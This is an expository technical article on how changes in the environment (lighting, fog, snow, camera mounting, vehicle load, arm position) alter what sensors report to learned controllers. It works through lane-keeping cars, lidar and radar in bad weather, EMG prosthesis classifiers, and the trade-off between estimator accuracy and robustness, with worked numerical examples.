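# How the training environment shapes what a controller's sensors tell it, and what happens when the environment changes

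## The control loop, its sensors and the training environment

A feedback controller holds a physical system near a desired condition by measuring it, computing and applying a correction, and measuring again. Thermostats, autopilots and cruise control work this way. In the simplest cases, the sensor measures the quantity of interest directly, as a thermometer measures temperature. Self-driving cars, drones and warehouse robots depend instead on cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), and software has to work out positions and speeds from the camera images. Engineers now mostly do this with neural networks trained on images for which they already know the correct positions and speeds.

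Each training image is taken in a particular place, at a particular time, weather and camera angle. The network learns how images relate to position under those conditions. If that relation changes, the network's output can be wrong even though the car, the road and the task are the same, and the controller will act on that output.

### One cycle of a lane-keeping car

When a car has to stay in the middle of its lane, its state, written x, is the set of quantities that matter for control. *Robust Offset-Free Lane-Keeping Control Framework for Vision-Only Automated Vehicles* (Lee, 2026) uses four: the car's sideways offset from the lane centre, its heading angle, and the rate at which each of these changes. The model advances in steps of 0.01 seconds and the car travels at about 20 metres per second, so it covers about 20 centimetres per step.

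The camera takes a picture. The picture depends on the state, because the lane markings move across it as the car drifts or turns. It also depends on the light, the road surface, the paint and the angle of the camera mount. These are environment parameters, written θ: properties of the surroundings or of the sensor's mounting that alter the readings without being part of the state to be controlled. Software crops and straightens the picture, and the numbers that come out are the features, z. The whole path from state to features is the feature map:

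z = φ_θ(x)

A perception map, p, runs the other way, from features to an estimate of the state. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, describe one in detail. A network called LaneNet takes a colour image of 512 by 256 pixels, nearly 400,000 numbers, and marks the pixels that belong to lane lines. A curve-fitting routine turns each line into a polynomial, a change of perspective gives the view from above, and two numbers remain: the car's distance d from the lane centre and the difference ψ between its heading and the lane's. The controller computes a steering angle from them:

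steering angle = ψ + arctan(K d / v)

Here v is the speed and K is a gain that sets how sharply the car steers back, and the controller caps the result at the largest angle the steering allows. With K at 1 per second and v at 20 metres per second, half a metre of offset gives about 1.4 degrees. The wheels turn, the car moves, and the dynamics f fix the next state from the present state x and the action u:

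estimate = p(z)

u = controller(estimate)

x_next = f(x, u)

In a closed loop, the controller's action changes the state, the state changes the sensor readings, and the readings determine the next action. Hsieh and colleagues write this as x_next = f(x, g(h(s(x, e)))), where x is the state, s the sensor, h the network, g the controller and e the environment parameters. Because e is an input to the sensor, the network's output, the controller's action and the next state all depend on it.

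The letters z and p come from Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*. Their perception error is the difference between the estimate and the truth, p(z) − Cx, where the matrix C picks out the part of the state that the sensor can reveal. For Lee's car, C keeps the offset and the heading and drops the two rates, which a Kalman filter (a standard method for estimating hidden quantities from a series of noisy readings) then reconstructs. Dean and colleagues write the features as a function of the state alone and leave environmental uncertainty to a footnote. With θ put back in, the definition becomes

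perception error = p(φ_θ(x)) − Cx

This quantity can change even if the car's position and the network stay the same, because θ can change. Suppose one metre of offset moves the lane 100 pixels across the picture, so a network trained on that camera in effect divides by 100. A garage then replaces the windscreen and refits the camera at a slightly different angle, which shifts everything in the picture 30 pixels to one side. The network still divides by 100, so its estimate is off by 0.3 metres at every position, and a centred car receives a steering command of almost one degree.

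The training environments are the values of θ under which engineers gathered the data. If there are few, the network may rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right output in the training environments but not in others. For example, if every training road has a grass verge at the same distance from the paint, the network can locate the lane by the edge of the grass, but this fails on a road without grass. Manufacturers declare an operating domain, the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. Hsieh and colleagues would like to derive that set from the control loop, as the range of environment parameters for which the car provably stays in its lane. They consider a direct proof infeasible because nobody knows exactly how the image depends on the environment.

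### Dusk, a new road and a heavier load

The feature map, the states the system visits and the dynamics can each differ between training and deployment. In the lane-keeping car example, each one changes while the other two stay the same.

A car 20 centimetres left of centre produces a different image at dusk than at noon, even though the car handles the same and the road has the same bends. This is an observation shift, in which the relation between state and features changes while the dynamics and the task stay the same.

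If the car moves from a motorway to a winding road in the same noon light, it spends more of its time at offsets and headings that were rare in the training data. Lee's equations treat road curvature as a separate disturbance term, and the matrices that describe the car are the same on both roads. A bend looks different from a straight even at the same offset and heading, so this example needs a convention for curvature. Here it counts as part of the state x; otherwise it would have to be part of θ.

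A learned driver can reach unfamiliar states even without a new road. In their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe how a driver that departs slightly from the behaviour it was trained to copy can enter states that are rare in its data, where it makes larger errors and departs further. A change in which states the system visits is called state drift, and perception error inside the loop can cause it even when the road stays the same.

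Loading 400 kilograms into the back of the car changes its dynamics in Lee's model, where vehicle mass appears in the coefficients. Ignoring the model's other terms, about 86 per cent of the car's sideways velocity carries over from one step to the next at the listed mass of 1,150 kilograms, and about 90 per cent at 1,550 kilograms with everything else equal. The same steering command therefore produces a different motion, but the camera image at any given offset and heading stays the same, provided the load does not tilt the car and camera.

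A change in the environment can affect both the sensors' readings and the system's dynamics. Rain, for example, puts reflections into the camera image and reduces the tyres' grip. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2020) allows for this by making both the sensor mapping g(x; E) and the dynamics f(x, u; E) depend on a single environment variable E, which covers obstacle fields, gusts of wind and objects to grasp. This suits the paper's purpose, which is to bound a policy's average cost over new environments drawn from the same distribution as the training ones. But when a policy performs poorly in a new E, that result alone doesn't show whether the sensing or the dynamics was responsible.

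### What the usual names leave open

Machine learning has several terms for mismatches between training and use, the most common of which is covariate shift. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) defines it as a change in the distribution of inputs while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. Its example is a classifier that learns to distinguish cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons. In concept shift, the relation between inputs and labels changes.

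These terms have not been used consistently. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, collected definitions of covariate shift. Several require the probability of each label given the input to stay the same, one requires it to change, and one paper gives two definitions that are not equivalent. They propose first asking whether the inputs cause the label or the label causes the inputs. In card fraud, the user's behaviour (the input) causes the label, so covariate shift makes sense. In medicine, the disease (the label) causes the symptoms (the inputs). For problems of this second kind, they replace covariate shift with prior probability shift, in which some labels become more common but each still produces the same inputs. Concept shift then means that the same label produces different inputs.

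Perception resembles the medical case, because the car's position causes the image. By these definitions, the winding road is a prior probability shift and dusk is a concept shift, although dusk would be a covariate shift by analogy with the photographs and cartoons. The heavier load has no separate name, because a classifier has no next state. It appears only as a change in the states the car visits, which makes it a prior probability shift, like the winding road.

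The usual measure of concept shift compares the labels that the same input has before and after the change. This works for the refitted camera, because an image from the training set can recur with the car 0.3 metres from where it used to be. But if the dusk images have no counterpart in the noon data, there is no shared input to compare, and Chen and Xia (2026) prove in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the measure then takes arbitrary values. Their replacement pairs each new input with nearby training inputs and compares the labels across the pairs. This gives a definite number, but one that depends on which images count as near to one another.

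"Out-of-distribution" is even vaguer. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* that the term specifies when the conditions changed, between training and deployment, but not what changed. "Non-stationary" likewise specifies only that the change happens during operation.

### Five components of a single step

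Wibowo and colleagues build their taxonomy from one step of interaction. The system is in a state s, an observation o arises from it, the policy picks an action a, the next state s′ follows, and a reward r scores the result. (Their s, o and a correspond to x, z and u.) The joint probability of the five factorises as

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) p(o | s) p(a | s, o) p(s′ | s, a) p(r | s, a, s′)

A shift can start in any of five factors: the initial-state distribution, the observation mechanism, the policy implementation (rounding the numbers in a network to fit cheaper hardware would alter it), the transition dynamics and the reward mechanism. The initial-state distribution counts as a source of shift only at the start of an episode. If the system later visits different states, Wibowo and colleagues treat that as a consequence of some other change, such as an observation shift.

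A small example shows why observations alone may not reveal the source of a change. An agent starts on the left with probability 0.7, and its camera is accurate. Later, it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and its camera is mirrored. The camera output is "left" 70 per cent of the time in both cases, so the distribution of observations is the same even though both the starting probabilities and the camera have changed. The change can become detectable once the agent acts and its movements appear reversed.

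One convention in the taxonomy matters a good deal for driving. Wibowo and colleagues count lighting, weather and backgrounds that stay fixed during an episode as part of the initial state, and lighting that moves during the episode as part of the dynamics. Only changes to the sensing itself, such as camera position or noise, count as changes in the observation mechanism. Dusk and the winding road therefore fall under one component:

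| Change | What differs in the loop | Term in Moreno-Torres and colleagues | Component in Wibowo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera refitted at a new angle | Feature map | Concept shift | Observation mechanism |
| Dusk, constant over the drive | Feature map | Concept shift | Initial-state distribution |
| Winding road | States visited | Prior probability shift | Initial-state distribution |
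| Heavier load | Dynamics | Prior probability shift | Transition dynamics |

Both ways of counting are valid. If the state includes the light, the function from state to image is the same at noon and at dusk. Keeping θ separate is useful because a lane-keeping controller needs the offset and the heading, not an estimate of the light, and dusk changes how the offset and heading relate to the image.

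The convention also affects how experiments are classified. Wibowo and colleagues mapped eleven experimental studies of robustness and adaptation, and none of them tested a change in the observation mechanism. They call the selection illustrative and do not suggest that such tests are missing from the wider literature; their own paper discusses benchmarks with moved cameras and noisy sensors. Two of the eleven studies changed what the agent's camera sees. One altered background colours in simulated cart-balancing and car-racing tasks, and the other altered lighting and textures in a video game, along with the number of enemies and the layout of the map. With θ separate from the state, both include a change of feature map, but that is still only two of the eleven, and only the colour experiment isolates the change.

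### Systems without an explicit estimate

The car described so far computes its offset and heading as numbers that an engineer can read. This is the classical modular design. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual order of its stages: sensing, localisation, perception, planning, and a control layer that issues steering, throttle and braking commands. An end-to-end system instead learns a single policy π from sensor data to driving output, without a separate estimate that its designers specified. People now use the term "end-to-end" loosely. Guan and colleagues observe that many current end-to-end systems keep internal maps of the scene or lists of objects, and that they count as end-to-end because their developers train those parts for the final driving behaviour.

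An end-to-end policy leaves out the estimate but still depends on θ. Its action is u = π(φ_θ(x)), so a change in θ alters the action at the same state, just as it alters p(φ_θ(x)) in the modular car. Hsieh and colleagues note that the output of the lane network in their modular design varies with lighting, texture and moisture on the pavement. Wibowo and colleagues compiled published results for policies that go straight from pixels to actions in CARLA, a driving simulator. Seven learning methods, tested without retraining in the hardest of three weather and lighting settings, lost between roughly 40 and 99 per cent of their training score. In the easiest setting, one method did slightly better than in training. The percentages are approximate because the training scores come from published graphs.

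The fault is easier to find in the design with an explicit estimate, because an engineer can park the car at a known offset, wait for dusk, and measure the perception error in centimetres. A pure pixel-to-steering policy outputs only a steering angle, which the engineer can't judge without some way of determining the correct angle.

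## How the environment changes what a sensor reports

A lane looks different at dusk because the light falling on the road helps to set the value of every pixel. For a matte surface in clear air, before the camera's software processes the picture,

pixel value = k × exposure time × illumination × reflectance

where k combines the lens aperture and the sensitivity of the chip. Suppose white paint gives a value of 180 and asphalt gives 30, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. At half the light the values fall to 90 and 15. The camera can restore them by doubling its exposure time from 10 to 20 milliseconds, but a car at 20 metres per second then covers 40 centimetres during the exposure instead of 20, which blurs nearby markings. At three times the light, the paint would come to 540, and the chip clips it to 255. Pale concrete with a normal value of 100 clips to 255 as well, so white paint on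 that concrete disappears.

Rain covers asphalt with a film of water that acts as a partial mirror. The reflection of a low sun can then be brighter than the paint on the road.

The lens and the mount determine where things appear in the picture. In the simplest camera model, a point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears f X / Z pixels from the middle, where f is the focal length in pixels. If f is 1,000, as in the example of the refitted camera, a point one metre to the side and 10 metres ahead appears 100 pixels from the middle. That camera's 30-pixel shift corresponds to a turn of 1.7 degrees. Tilt affects distance estimates. For a level camera 1.4 metres above a flat road, a spot 20 metres ahead appears 70 pixels below the horizon. If luggage in the boot lifts the car's nose by one degree, the spot moves down to about 87 pixels below the horizon's original position, and software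 that assumes a level camera places it 16 metres away. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists vibration and heat among the causes of such misalignment.

### Fog and Koschmieder's law

Fog scatters some of an object's light out of the camera's line of sight and scatters daylight into it. The added glow is known as airlight. *Haze Visibility Enhancement* (2016) derives the standard image model from these two effects, assuming that pixel values are proportional to the incoming light:

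I = J t + A (1 − t)

J is the pixel value in clear air and A is the value of fog so deep that nothing shows through it. The transmission t is the fraction of the object's light that arrives directly. Each metre of uniform fog removes the same fraction of the remaining light, so t = exp(−αd) for an object at distance d, where the extinction coefficient α is larger in thicker fog.

Weather reports give visibility instead of α. Koschmieder's law, from the 1920s, connects the two by considering a black object against the horizon sky. Airlight brightens the object and the patch of sky beside it equally, so it cancels out of the difference between them, and this difference shrinks as exp(−αd). Dividing by the brightness of the sky gives the contrast, which for a black object starts at 1 (ignoring the sign). Lee and Shang (2016), in *Visibility*, give 2 per cent as the usual value for the smallest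 contrast the eye can detect. The object therefore disappears at the distance V where

exp(−αV) = 0.02, which gives V = ln(50) / α = 3.912 / α

With a visibility of 100 metres, α is 0.039 per metre. For an object 50 metres away, t is exp(−1.956), so about 14 per cent of its light arrives directly. If A is 200, the paint and asphalt from the earlier example have values of 197 and 176, and the difference has shrunk from 150 to 21. At 100 metres the difference is 3, and at 150 metres both values round to 200.

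The 2 per cent threshold is a convention, and some organisations use another. IALA's *Meteorological Visibility*, a dictionary entry from the international body for lighthouses and other aids to navigation, gives 5 per cent as the World Meteorological Organization's value for practical observations. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) also uses 5 per cent to simulate fog in street scenes. With this threshold, the formula becomes V = 2.996 / α, and a reported visibility of 100 metres means thinner fog, in which 22 per cent of the light from 50 metres away arrives instead of 14 per cent. Combining a visibility from one convention with the constant from the other makes the simulated fog's density wrong by about 30 per cent.

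Lee and Shang also argue that the law works for edges and small objects but underestimates how far away people can notice large ones. The derivation compares two neighbouring points and treats all scattered light as lost. But fog deflects much of the light it scatters only slightly, so light from a large object still arrives from roughly the right direction. Their example is a 6-metre boat seen from 100 metres, which spans about 200 times the smallest angle the eye can resolve. A sailor can notice it as a dark mass well before its outline is clear. Lane markings are thin, so the law should work better for them than for a lorry.

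### Lidar in fog, rain and snow

A lidar times the echo of an infrared pulse, so the light crosses the fog twice. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, start from a standard model of the received power. For a solid object at range R, the peak of the echo is

echo = C ρ exp(−2αR) / R²

C contains the pulse power and the instrument's properties, and ρ is the object's surface reflectivity. The environment affects both α and ρ.

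Comparing a lidar with a camera in the same fog requires α at the lidar's wavelength. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) uses one coefficient, computed from the visibility, for both sensors. On that assumption, when the visibility is 100 metres, 2 per cent of the light survives the trip to an object 50 metres away and back, because the trip is as long as the visibility. The echo also weakens with the square of the range, so it is as weak as an echo from the same object about 350 metres away in clear air, provided the object fills the beam at both distances.

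Fog also produces its own echo, because droplets all along the beam scatter light back to the sensor. Their combined signal peaks close to the sensor. If that peak is higher than the echo from a car farther away, a lidar that records only the strongest return places a point in empty air near the sensor and none on the car. Hahner and colleagues calculate a case in which thick fog hides an object 30 metres away in this way. The false points depend on the scene as well as the weather. In their real recordings of a road with a hill on one side and open ground on the other, the false points appear almost entirely on the open side, because the hill returns a stronger echo than the fog does.

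Rain weakens echoes too. *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)* (2021) simulates the effect of bad weather on lidar. It removes points whose echo is too weak for the sensor to detect and gives the remaining points a random range error that depends on signal strength. Water on the ground can also make points disappear. *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2022) models a wet road as a mixture of dry surface and water, weighted by how far the water fills the road's texture, and deletes any point whose resulting echo is below the noise floor.

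Snow can both hinder and help lidar detection. Falling flakes hide objects, weaken the pulse and add false points. In WADS-3D, a set of lidar scans from Michigan's Upper Peninsula, flakes account for 0.7 to 28 per cent of the points in a scan. Yet Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, found that five car detectors trained in clear weather became more accurate as snowfall got heavier. The trend persisted after they filtered out the flakes, and also appeared in a Canadian dataset recorded with a different lidar. They attribute the trend to the cars, which returned more points in heavier snow. They propose that settled snow enlarges a car's surface and covers glossy paint, which reflects much of the beam away, with a matte layer that scatters light in all directions, but they have not tested this physically. If they are right, a snowstorm increases both α and ρ, and simulations that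 model only the falling flakes will predict the wrong trend.

### Radar and gyroscopes

Automotive radar works at a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, at least 100 times the diameter of a fog droplet, so the waves pass through fog almost unaffected. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset, therefore adds fog to its camera and lidar data and leaves the radar data unchanged.

Radar is also sensitive to nearby metal surfaces, which reflect its signal like mirrors. If a car is driving 3 metres from a guardrail, some of the radar signal bounces off the rail to the car and returns by the same path. This echo takes as long as one from a car 3 metres behind the rail, so the radar also records a ghost car there. Possenti and colleagues list these ghosts alongside water and dust on the sensor's cover, a misaligned antenna, and calibration that drifts with temperature.

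Temperature affects inertial sensors too. A gyroscope measures the rate of turn, and its output at rest is slightly off zero. Suppose this zero point shifts by 0.02 degrees per second as the device warms up. If a car relies on the gyroscope alone, its heading estimate is wrong by 1.2 degrees after a minute. If the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, its position estimate is by then about 13 metres off to the side.

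### Five kinds of change to the feature map

Possenti and colleagues sort sensor problems by whether they originate in hardware, the environment, calibration, software, or a combination of these. Knowing the origin helps determine which safety standard applies. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers equipment that works as designed but performs too poorly for the conditions. For state estimation, a problem's effect on the features matters more than its origin. In the table, φ₀ is the feature map in the training environment.

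| Change | Features in the new environment | Physical example | What is needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added offset | φ₀(x) + b | A gyroscope's zero point shifts with heat | One reading at a known state |
| Changed gain | a φ₀(x), with a not zero | A new lens has a longer focal length | One reading at a known state where φ₀(x) is not zero |
| Invertible distortion | h(φ₀(x)), with h one-to-one | A wide-angle lens bends straight lane lines | The inverse of h, from calibration |
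| Loss of information | The same for two different states | Snow covers the camera lens | Another sensor, or earlier readings |
| New irrelevant features | φ₀(x) together with extra features n | Radar ghosts appear behind a guardrail | A way to tell n from the rest |

The error from a changed gain depends on the state, unlike the refitted camera's constant error. If the focal length is 10 per cent too long, the network estimates an offset of half a metre as 55 centimetres, but it still places a centred car correctly.

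Fog combines several of these changes. At a single distance, the image formula amounts to a gain of t and an offset of A(1 − t). Distance varies across the picture, so each part needs its own correction. *Joint Defogging and Demosaicking* (2016) solves the formula for the clear image:

J = (I − A(1 − t)) / t

This requires t and A, which a camera in real fog doesn't have. *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images* (2025) addresses this by using two cameras, which can determine distance by comparing their views. Even with exact values of t and A, dividing by 0.14 multiplies the camera's noise by seven. At 150 metres, where the paint and the asphalt both have a value of 200, no correction can separate them.

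When two states produce identical features, the lost information sets a minimum perception error. If a car 40 centimetres left of centre and a car 40 centimetres right of centre produce the same features, the perception map must return the same estimate for both, so it is wrong by at least 40 centimetres for one of them. In general, the larger of the two errors is at least half the distance between Cx₁ and Cx₂, and more training data can't reduce that limit. Other sensors can separate the two states, and so can earlier readings, since a car can't cross 80 centimetres of lane in a tenth of a second. Complete loss of information also happens on real roads. *RAF* (2026) sorts the 58 sequences of K-Radar, a dataset with camera, lidar and radar recordings, by the quality of the camera image. In nine of them, snow, rain or fog covers the whole image and no object is visible.

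Dense fog may have a similar effect on lidar. Hahner and colleagues tested a car detector called PV-RCNN on real recordings, using average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards finding cars and penalises false detections. After training in clear weather, the detector scored 77 in clear weather and 46 in dense fog. Adding simulated fog to its training data raised the dense-fog score only to 47. Training on fog would probably have helped more if the fog had only distorted the points in a learnable way. This evidence is indirect, because the simulation may be inaccurate and the foggy recordings contained different traffic.

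Irrelevant features are harmless if software can recognise and remove them. Some lidars record both the strongest and the last return of each pulse, and Hahner and colleagues tried keeping only the points that appear in both, reasoning that the others can't come from solid objects. This raised PV-RCNN's score in dense fog by only 0.2 points. When Yang and Bos filtered out snowflakes, average precision improved by an average of 6.7 per cent on WADS-3D but barely changed on the Canadian data, which had fewer snow points.

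Undoing an offset, a gain or a distortion also requires knowing which environment the system is in. If the camera's mounting is unknown, a lane that appears 30 pixels to one side could mean either that the car is centred and the camera has been refitted, or that the car is off-centre and the camera is in its original mount. A change that could be inverted if θ were known therefore acts like a loss of information until θ can be determined from something else.

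### Muscle signals and the position of the arm

In one experiment on prosthetic hands, a second sensor did reveal θ. A myoelectric prosthesis is a motorised hand or arm that its wearer controls with the remaining muscles. Electrodes on the skin measure the muscles' electrical activity (electromyography, or EMG), and a classifier infers from it which movement the wearer intends. The intended movement corresponds to the state x, and the position of the arm, on which the sensors are mounted, is an environment parameter.

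*Current Trends and Confounding Factors in Myoelectric Control* explains why the same intention produces different signals when the arm moves. Muscle slides under the skin, so an electrode may end up over different fibres. Other muscles contract to hold the arm up and add activity unrelated to the hand. The brachioradialis, for instance, lies in the forearm but also helps bend the elbow. In some prostheses, the contact between electrode and skin also changes.

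Geng, Zhou and Li (2012), in *Toward attenuating the impact of arm positions on electromyography pattern-recognition based motion*, measured the effect of arm position in five people who had lost a hand and part of the forearm. Each made six wrist and hand movements, or rested, in five arm positions. They repeated every movement ten times per position and held it for four seconds, while eight sensors on the residual forearm recorded EMG and acceleration. The researchers trained a simple linear classifier on the first half of the recordings and tested it on the second half. The classifier was wrong 7.3 per cent of the time when training and test data came from the same arm position, and 29.9 per cent of the time when they came from different positions.

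The signals still contained the necessary information in every position, because a classifier trained in any of the five made errors of only 4.7 to 10.4 per cent there. Most of the loss came from applying a map learned in one position to signals from another. Geng and colleagues tried three remedies:

| Classifier | Error in the training position | Error in other positions | Average error over all five positions |
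|---|---|---|---|
| EMG, trained in one position | 7.3% | 29.9% | 25.4% |
| EMG and acceleration, trained in one position | 5.6% | 73.9% | 60.2% |
| EMG, trained in all five positions | – | – | 10.8% |
| Acceleration identifies the position, then an EMG classifier for that position | – | – | 9.0% |

Adding acceleration data made the classifier more accurate in the arm position it was trained in but much less accurate in other positions, where its error was close to the 86 per cent expected from random guessing among seven classes. An accelerometer responds to the direction of gravity, so its reading changes more with the position of the arm than with the movement of the hand. For the same reason, it identified the arm position, θ, with an error of only 0.7 per cent. Using the accelerometer only to choose among five EMG classifiers gave the lowest average error, although the advantage over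 training on all positions together is small for a study of five people. Geng and colleagues classified the recordings after the session, so nobody was operating a prosthesis and correcting its mistakes.

*The effects of limb position and grasped load on hand gesture classification* (Young, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested the weight of the grasped object as well as limb position. Twenty-seven people without amputations gripped an object in four ways, at eight limb positions, with up to a kilogram of added weight. An EMG classifier trained and tested with the elbow at a right angle and no added weight was 99.8 per cent accurate. When a classifier was trained in one position and tested in the other seven, its median accuracy ranged from 52 per cent with no added weight to 67 per cent with a kilogram. Guessing would give 25 per cent. Changing only the weight also lowered accuracy, to medians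 of 67 to 76 per cent. These figures may overstate the problem for people who wear a prosthesis, since in Geng and colleagues' study the error between positions was 40.9 per cent for participants' intact arms and 29.9 per cent for the amputated side.

Young and colleagues also placed pressure sensors around the forearm to detect muscle bulging. When classifiers were trained in one position, combining EMG and pressure gave a median accuracy of about 74 per cent, hardly better than pressure alone in most cases. When the training data included every position and weight, the combination reached 93 per cent, compared with 84 for EMG alone and 74 for pressure alone. Adding the second sensor therefore helped most when the training data covered the conditions of use. *Muscle myography for human–machine interfaces*, a review of the field, also recommends training in several positions but warns that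 longer recording sessions can tire the user. Young and colleagues' participants each spent about three hours performing 480 grasps.

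## What can be learned from the environments in the data

Data gathered in one environment contain examples of only one feature map. A hundred thousand more pictures of the same road at noon help determine more precisely how the picture relates to the car's position at noon, but they are compatible with any relation at dusk. How much this matters depends on which features the learner relies on, and a small calculation shows how an ordinary learner selects them.

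### An estimator with two features

Let the state x be a single number with mean 0 and variance 1, and let two features carry information about it:

z₁ = x + noise of variance 1

z₂ = θx + noise of variance 0.1

In the lane-keeping car, z₁ could come from worn lane paint and z₂ from the sharp edge of a grass verge. The paint is hard to see but relates to the car's offset in the same way everywhere. The verge is easy to see, and it runs at the same distance from the lane on every training road, so θ = 1 in all the training data. At θ = 0, z₂ contains only noise, and at θ = −1 it moves in the opposite direction, as in a mirrored image.

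Least squares chooses the weights w₁ and w₂ that minimise the average squared error of w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ on the training data. With independent noises, each weight is proportional to one over the feature's noise variance, which is 1 for z₁ and 10 for z₂. Dividing both by 12 (their sum, plus 1 for the variance of x itself) gives

estimate = (1/12) z₁ + (10/12) z₂

For any pair of weights and any θ, the error is

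squared error = (w₁ + θw₂ − 1)² + w₁² + 0.1 w₂²

The last two terms come from the noise and add up to 0.076 whatever θ is. The first term is 0.007 at θ = 1, 0.84 at θ = 0 and 3.06 at θ = −1, so the total error is 0.083 in training, 0.92 at θ = 0 and 3.14 at θ = −1. A constant guess of zero has an error of 1. At θ = −1 the trained estimator is therefore about three times worse than having no sensors. (These are errors on single readings; in a closed loop the estimate also affects the next x.)

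An estimator that uses z₁ alone, with a weight of one half, has an error of 0.5 in every environment. In the training environment this is six times the error of the two-feature estimator, so the training data give no reason to choose it. The two-feature estimator also has the lower error in any other environment where θ is between about 0.32 and 1.88.

Now suppose that half the training data are mirrored examples, with θ = −1. Then z₂ rises with x in one half and falls with x in the other. These relations cancel, so linear least squares gives z₂ zero weight.

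| Share of training data with θ = −1 | Weight on z₁ | Weight on z₂ | Error at θ = 1 | Error at θ = 0 | Error at θ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.083 | 0.92 | 3.14 |
| 10% | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 1.60 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Replacing a tenth of the data with mirrored examples halves the error in the mirrored environment and nearly doubles it in the familiar one.

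### The theorem on accuracy and robustness

Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, prove that a trade-off like this holds for a whole class of estimators. Their system moves in steps:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + w(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + v(t)

Here y is the measurement that a trained perception map extracts from the camera, w is a random disturbance to the motion, and v is the perception error. Both w and v are Gaussian with mean zero and independent from step to step, and R is the covariance of v. The matrix A is stable, so the state returns towards zero by itself if nothing disturbs it. The estimator is a linear filter. At each step it predicts the next measurement, then corrects its estimate by a fixed gain K times the difference between the actual and predicted measurements.

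P(K) is a filter's long-run mean squared error at the training noise level, and S(K), its sensitivity, is how much that error rises for each unit of extra noise variance on every measurement. Suppose an engineer accepts any error up to δ and picks the least sensitive filter within that limit. The lowest possible δ is the Kalman filter's error, and the highest worth considering is the error at K = 0, where the filter ignores the camera. By the theorem, the chosen filter's sensitivity falls strictly as δ rises between these limits.

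The simplest case fits on a line. Take A = 0 and C = 1, so that x is a fresh random number with variance 1 at every step. Then

P(K) = (1 − K)² + K²R and S(K) = K²

In clear weather, with R = 0.1, the most accurate gain is 0.91, which gives an error of 0.09. If rain raises R to 2, that filter's error rises to 1.66. A filter with K = 0.5 has an error of 0.28 in clear weather and 0.75 in rain. At K = 0, the error is 1 in both. Any reduction in K from 0.91 lowers K² but raises the clear-weather error, so no gain improves both.

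The general proof applies the same idea to matrices. Al Makdah and colleagues minimise S(K) + λP(K), where λ sets how heavily error counts relative to sensitivity. They show that each λ has exactly one best gain and that P falls as λ rises. At every such gain, the slopes of S and P point in opposite directions, so a small change that lowers one raises the other.

Simulations extend the result somewhat beyond its assumptions. In one, a vehicle followed a path using position measurements, which the engineers assumed had a noise variance of 0.1 in each direction. At that variance, the Kalman filter tracked the path more closely than a filter designed for robustness, but the robust filter did better when the variance was 2.5. The theorem doesn't cover this vehicle, because its position does not drift back to zero by itself. In another test, the perception errors came from clear and rainy weather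 in the CARLA simulator and were not Gaussian. Of six filters, the most accurate in clear weather again had the largest relative loss of accuracy in rain.

The theorem is narrower than its title suggests. It covers only changes in the size of the noise, with C, which relates state to measurement, held fixed. It therefore does not cover a mirrored image, which would change C, or the refitted camera, which adds a constant error of 0.3 metres that zero-mean noise cannot represent. The two-feature estimator does involve a changed map, but it is one example and does not prove a general result. The theorem also assumes that the gain K is fixed in advance, so it does not apply to a filter that measures the current noise and adjusts K accordingly. The proof does not involve training data. Al Makdah and colleagues argue that larger and more varied training sets increase robustness but reduce accuracy,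 but this follows only if the sole effect of the varied data is to make the engineer assume more noise everywhere.

### When varied data remove the trade-off

In the two-feature example, equal training at θ = 1 and θ = −1 made the estimator much less accurate because it had to be one fixed weighted sum. However, the readings can be used to identify the environment, because the average of the product z₁z₂ is θ. A single product is very noisy, but if θ stays constant, the average over 25 independent readings has the wrong sign less than 1 per cent of the time. An estimator that uses the sign of this average to set the sign of its weight on z₂ has an error below 0.1 in both environments, close to the original 0.083.

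Learning such a rule requires both varied data and memory. If θ = 1 throughout the data, the average product never changes and there is nothing to connect it to. Without memory, the linear estimator only moves along the trade-off, even when the data are varied.

The same is true of the car with the refitted camera. Suppose the training data include random mounting angles that shift the picture by about 30 pixels either way, and that the car's offset typically varies by 0.3 metres, which also moves the lane by 30 pixels. If the lane's position in the picture is the only feature, half of its variation comes from the mount. Least squares therefore halves the feature's weight, and a car half a metre off centre is estimated to be only 25 centimetres off, even if its camera is perfectly mounted. But if the car's bonnet is also in view, its position in the picture shifts with the mount and not with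 the lane. Subtracting the bonnet's position from the lane's removes the mounting error without reducing accuracy.

A controller can gain from memory in the same way. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give a very short example:

x_next = a x + u, where a is either 1.1 or −1.1

Without control, x grows in magnitude by 10 per cent per step whether a is 1.1 or −1.1. A controller without memory sets u = kx and needs a + k to lie between −1 and 1. That requires a negative k for a = 1.1 and a positive k for a = −1.1, so no single k works. A controller that remembers the previous x can stabilise both cases by setting u to −0.21 times that value. The controller has to counteract a x. Since x is roughly a times the previous x, a x is roughly a² times the previous x, and a² is 1.21 in both cases. This example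 varies the dynamics and not the sensors, but here too the right response depends on something that the present reading doesn't contain.

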